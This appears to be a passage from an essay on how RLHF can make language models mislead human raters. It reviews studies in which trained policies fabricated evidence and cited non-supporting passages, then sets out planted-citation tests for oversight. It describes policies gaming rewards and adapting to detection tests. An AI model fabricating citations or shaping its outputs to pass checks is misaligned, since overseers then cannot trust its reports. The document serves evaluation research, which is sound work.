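Wrong years and scrambled titles made the models less likely to prefer the altered answer, by 6 to 20 points depending on the model and the change. Swapping the web addresses in the list, so that titles no longer matched their links, reduced that preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two of the models. A link to the wrong paper is the more serious flaw for anyone checking the claim, but it hardly changes how the list looks. The experiment measured preference rather than detection, but training a policy on such ratings would reward tidy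 references more than correct links.

### A policy before and after training

These studies relate style to preference but don't follow a policy through training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this and had people judge the answers from before and after. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

They used reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, a dataset built by Pang and colleagues, and kept two choices for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose an answer and write an argument for it. It was a version of Llama-2-7B, a small and now long outdated model, which they had first trained to imitate arguments from an earlier study.

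They then trained it in two separate runs with different reward models:

- The task-specific reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. These people had worked without a time limit.
- The general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers to their own questions.

For the evaluation, the team hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each person practiced on ten arguments, and the team dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model said. The remaining 35 had three minutes per question to read the argument, consult the article and decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and didn't know which version of the policy had written the argument.

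Training barely changed how often the policy was right, but it had a large effect on how often people accepted its wrong answers:

| Reward model | Wrong answers approved before training | After training | Wrong answers caught before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| General | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |

These rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Each question had only one wrong choice, so both versions defended the same mistake and only their arguments differed. That makes the comparison unusually useful for a planted-citation test.

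Evaluators stated their confidence on a five-point scale, and anything at or below 50% was treated as not approving, so "I'm not sure" counted as a catch. Evaluators also didn't have to identify the bad evidence to be credited with a catch. A stricter definition of a catch would probably have produced lower counts both before and after training.

The sample was small, with about 100 questions that both versions got wrong. If one person judged each argument, the 95% interval for the 24-point rise under the task-specific reward runs from about 11 to 38 points. Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators under the task-specific reward and 76% under the general one, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. Evaluators also kept trying, using the full three minutes on average for both versions.

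Under the task-specific reward, the evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points, while their approval of all answers rose by only 6, so their approval of correct answers probably fell. Greater leniency alone doesn't explain this change. The evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

#### What changed in the arguments

The policy made up evidence both before and after training. At first, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer, which revealed the mistake, but after training it looked relevant.

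One question was about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The untrained policy defended the wrong answer with general remarks about costs. The trained policy presented passages with economic figures in billions of dollars, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. An evaluator replied that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

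The policy also quoted real sentences from the articles that didn't prove its point. In one case, both versions claimed that the rulers in a science-fiction story were aliens, not robots, and quoted passages as proof. The evaluators said that the first version's quotations didn't support the claim but that the second version's argument gave the evidence needed. In a citation test, the invented passages would count as fabricated citations and the irrelevant ones as non-supporting citations. The trained arguments were also more consistent; before training, the policy sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other.

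Wen and colleagues didn't measure how much each change contributed, so it's unclear whether the evidence or the logic did more to persuade people.

#### A different reward and a failed detector

In a smaller experiment on 160 of the questions, the team rewarded the policy only for choosing the correct answer. The policy became more accurate, and approval of its wrong answers rose much less. Its arguments remained unconvincing, and evaluators often said they weren't sure. This suggests that the problem came from what the reward measured, and that reinforcement learning doesn't always make wrong answers more convincing.

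The team ran a parallel experiment on computer programs, where people's approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They used these programs to test a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its output is flawed. On a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, an earlier probe of this kind would rate a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one 99.3% of the time. On the programs from ordinary training, the probe did little better than guessing, even after the team tried to improve it.

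That result is about software that reads a model's internals, so it isn't direct evidence about human raters. But it is a clear example of a detector that worked on deliberate flaws and failed on flaws that arose in training.

### What the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model received the question, the two choices and the policy's argument, but not the article. It therefore could not check whether a quotation was real, and could only score how convincing the argument sounded.

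The policy had a similar problem because the training code cut each article down to its opening. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and it classified the text as insufficient in about 88% of cases. A policy that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by arguing better for a guess. When the researchers reran the original code, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

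In a follow-up experiment, both models received the full article. This required a newer policy, Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. The policy also reasoned before answering, and the reward model was told which quotations matched the article exactly. Under the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

When they reintroduced the missing-text problem but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore depend on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing articles. They tested only one of the two question-answering rewards and didn't retrain the programming model.

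The original team replied that the limits were deliberate, since people with little time can't check a long article either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never explained this. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the article. But it also omits the article from the policy's inputs, though the policy received part of it, so a reader couldn't have worked out from the table what each model received.

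This critique seriously weakens the claim that standard training makes models more misleading, but people still approved far more wrong answers after this particular training. Chandna and colleagues didn't have anyone judge their policy's arguments, and nobody else appears to have repeated that part of the study. Their policy may have made fewer mistakes but given more convincing arguments for the remaining 28%.

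The flawed setup is also fairly realistic for citations. GopherCite's reward model had a similar limitation, as does any reward model that reads only an answer and its reference list, or any rater who doesn't open the sources. The experiment is best read as evidence of what can happen when neither the reward model nor a hurried rater can check the evidence properly. I expect a smaller effect where the reward model receives the sources, but no published human study has measured it.

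### Separating style from changes in the raters

A detection rate can fall for reasons other than style. Experienced raters may have left, or the developer may have shortened deadlines. To separate the effect of style from these causes, the evaluator needs two sets of planted flaws. The fixed set is planted in answers from the first checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved at the start of training. The fresh set has new flaws planted in answers from whichever checkpoint is current, so it has that checkpoint's style.

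| Planted set | Detection at the first checkpoint | Detection at a later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, in the first checkpoint's style | 54% | 53% | −1 point |
| Fresh, in each checkpoint's own style | 54% | 38% | −16 points |

The one-point drop on the fixed set reflects changes in the raters and their working conditions. Subtracting it from the 16-point drop leaves about 15 points due to style, if the flaws in the two sets are equally hard to catch.

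Both sets are in the same style at the first checkpoint, so their results should match apart from chance. If they differ by more than that, the people making the flaws probably worked differently on the two sets. If they match, the effect of style is the gap between the sets at the later checkpoint, which is 53% minus 38%, or 15 points. The evaluator should therefore give both sets to the same raters during the same weeks, in random order. Detecting a 15-point gap takes about 170 independent judgments of each set. With 100 of each, the margin of error is nearly 14 points either way, so a true gap of 15 points could easily be measured as 3 or 4.

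#### Keeping the flaws equally hard

The comparison fails if the fresh flaws are subtler for reasons unrelated to style. The safest approach is to plant the same flaw in both sets. The evaluator puts the same question to both checkpoints, finds a claim that appears in both answers, and attaches the same wrong source to it. In the clinic example, both answers would say the drop in missed appointments lasted a year and cite the three-month report. Different raters would then judge the two versions.

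Many pairs of answers won't share a suitable claim. The evaluator could instead have the later checkpoint rewrite the fixed answers in its own style, without changing the claims or the sources. Someone has to compare each rewrite with the original, because small changes in wording can remove the flaw. If "the drop lasted a year" becomes "the drop continued after the first weeks", the three-month report supports it. Rewriting also doesn't capture every effect of training, such as changes in which claims the policy makes.

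An answer's length and number of citations are harder to classify. If a later checkpoint gives eight citations where the first gave four, a rater with time to check three of them is half as likely to reach the flawed one. This drop results from the learned style, so it belongs in the style's total effect on detection. But to learn whether the wording itself persuades people, an evaluator should also compare answers with equal numbers of citations.

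#### Old answers in a new queue

After the policy has trained for months, the fixed set's answers may look dated beside the rest of the queue, and raters may recognize them as tests. Raters would then check those answers more carefully, and the gap between the sets would overstate the effect of style. To hide the tests, the developer can mix in some ordinary answers from the first checkpoint.

The evaluator also has to retire each item after one round, so the fixed set must start with enough items to divide at random into one batch per checkpoint. The set is "fixed" in the sense that every batch uses the same method and style, though the individual answers differ.

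#### How the style lowers detection

Clean controls in both styles show whether raters have become less able to spot the flaws or just more trusting. Detection might fall from 54% to 38% in the new style. If false alarms stay at 8%, d-prime, which measures how well raters distinguish flawed citations from sound ones, falls from 1.5 to 1.1, so the new style makes the flaws harder to spot. If false alarms also fall, to 3%, d-prime is about 1.6, so raters can still tell the difference but need stronger evidence before they object to an answer in this style.

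Records of which sources raters opened can further narrow down why detection fell. If 60% of raters opened the flawed source at first and 90% of those caught the flaw, detection started at 54%. It could fall to 38% because only 42% now open the source, perhaps because a confident tone or a long quotation makes checking seem unnecessary. It could also fall to 38% because 60% still open the source but only 63% of them catch the flaw. Worledge and colleagues measured slower checking of paraphrased text, which could contribute to either pattern.

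### What a falling rate justifies

If detection falls only on the fresh set, and by more than chance would explain, the developer has reason to trust recent approvals less. The fall doesn't show that the policy is making more mistakes. Suppose 30% of the policy's answers have a flawed citation and raters catch 54% of these. Nearly 14 answers in 100 are then flawed but approved, and they reach the training data. If detection falls to 38% while training halves the share of flawed answers to 15%, that number drops to about 9. If the share stays at 30%, it rises to nearly 19. The developer needs an expert audit of a sample of answers to know which is happening.

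A fall in the detection rate does not show that the policy aims to mislead raters, because the reward alone can explain it. The right response is the same in either case.

Before changing anything, the evaluator should repeat the comparison with new flaws, since a 15-point gap in one round could partly be luck. If the gap persists, the developer has several options:

- **Stop using recent ratings for the time being.** The developer can keep approvals of answers in the new style out of the reward model's data until experts have rechecked a sample. Otherwise the next reward model will learn the same preference more strongly.
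- **Change what raters see.** The rating page can show the relevant passage beside each claim, or put all answers into a common format. Zhao and colleagues told their models to write plain text and had another model tidy the result. This removes bold type and bullet points, but a confident unsupported sentence stays confident.
- **Reward support separately.** Raters can judge each citation before giving an overall preference, and the developer can train the policy on both judgments. The reward model should receive the source, as it did in the rerun by Chandna and colleagues. Checking quotations by software is a useful addition, but it exposes only invented ones.
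- **Go back to an earlier checkpoint.** This restores the old style for the moment. If the reward stays the same, further training will probably bring the new style back.

Changing the reward seems the most promising of these because it removes the cause, and the smaller experiment by Wen and colleagues is consistent with this. It's also the slowest and most expensive. More rater time or AI assistance could help sooner, but the policy may adapt to the new conditions too, so the evaluator has to keep testing.

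It's better to decide in advance how large a fall in the catch rate will trigger each response, because people will explain away a bad result once a training run has cost millions of dollars. For example, a developer might commit to an expert audit if the catch rate on the fresh set falls 10 points below the rate on the fixed set, and to stopping the run if the audit shows that raters are missing more flawed answers.

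### When training adapts to the test

A planted-citation test loses value once the developer optimizes for it, even if no planted item ever enters the training data. The simplest case is choosing among training recipes by their detection rates. Suppose a developer tries 20 recipes, measures each with 100 planted items, and keeps the one with the highest rate. If all 20 have a true rate of 54%, the best will score about 63% on average, by luck alone. The developer has to measure the chosen recipe again on new items to get an unbiased estimate.

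Rewarding the policy directly for a high detection rate would favor answers that are easy to check, but it is riskier because the policy could find a style that makes only planted flaws easy to catch. For example, it could learn to repeat each paper's title in the sentence that cites it. A rater would then notice at once when an evaluator had swapped the source, but a natural flaw in which the policy names the right paper and misreports its findings would be as hard to notice as before. Detection of planted flaws would rise without any benefit to the training data.

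Training can also change which mistakes the policy makes. In the programming experiment, the trained policy wrote fewer of the common errors that evaluators looked for first, and its wrong programs often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. Similarly, a policy that cites sources could stop citing papers on the wrong subject, which raters notice, but keep citing papers that support only half of a claim. If the evaluator keeps planting the original mix of flaws, raters could catch planted flaws at the same rate in both the fixed and the fresh set while missing a growing share of the policy's own mistakes.

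To notice this, the evaluator has to audit natural flaws at several checkpoints and update the mix of flaws in the fresh set to match. The two sets would then differ in mix as well as style, so it's best to report the fresh set's catch rate twice, weighted once to the original mix and once to the current one. In a hypothetical case, raters might catch 38% of the fresh flaws with the original mix and 29% with the current one. The 15-point gap between the fixed set and the 38% rate would still be the effect of style, and the further 9-point drop would come from the policy's new mistakes.

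The developer should also reserve some planted items for occasional use and keep their results from the people who tune the training. These items can include kinds of flaws that the regular sets never contain, such as a citation to a retracted paper. If detection rises on the regular items but not on the reserved ones, the improvement is probably specific to the regular items.
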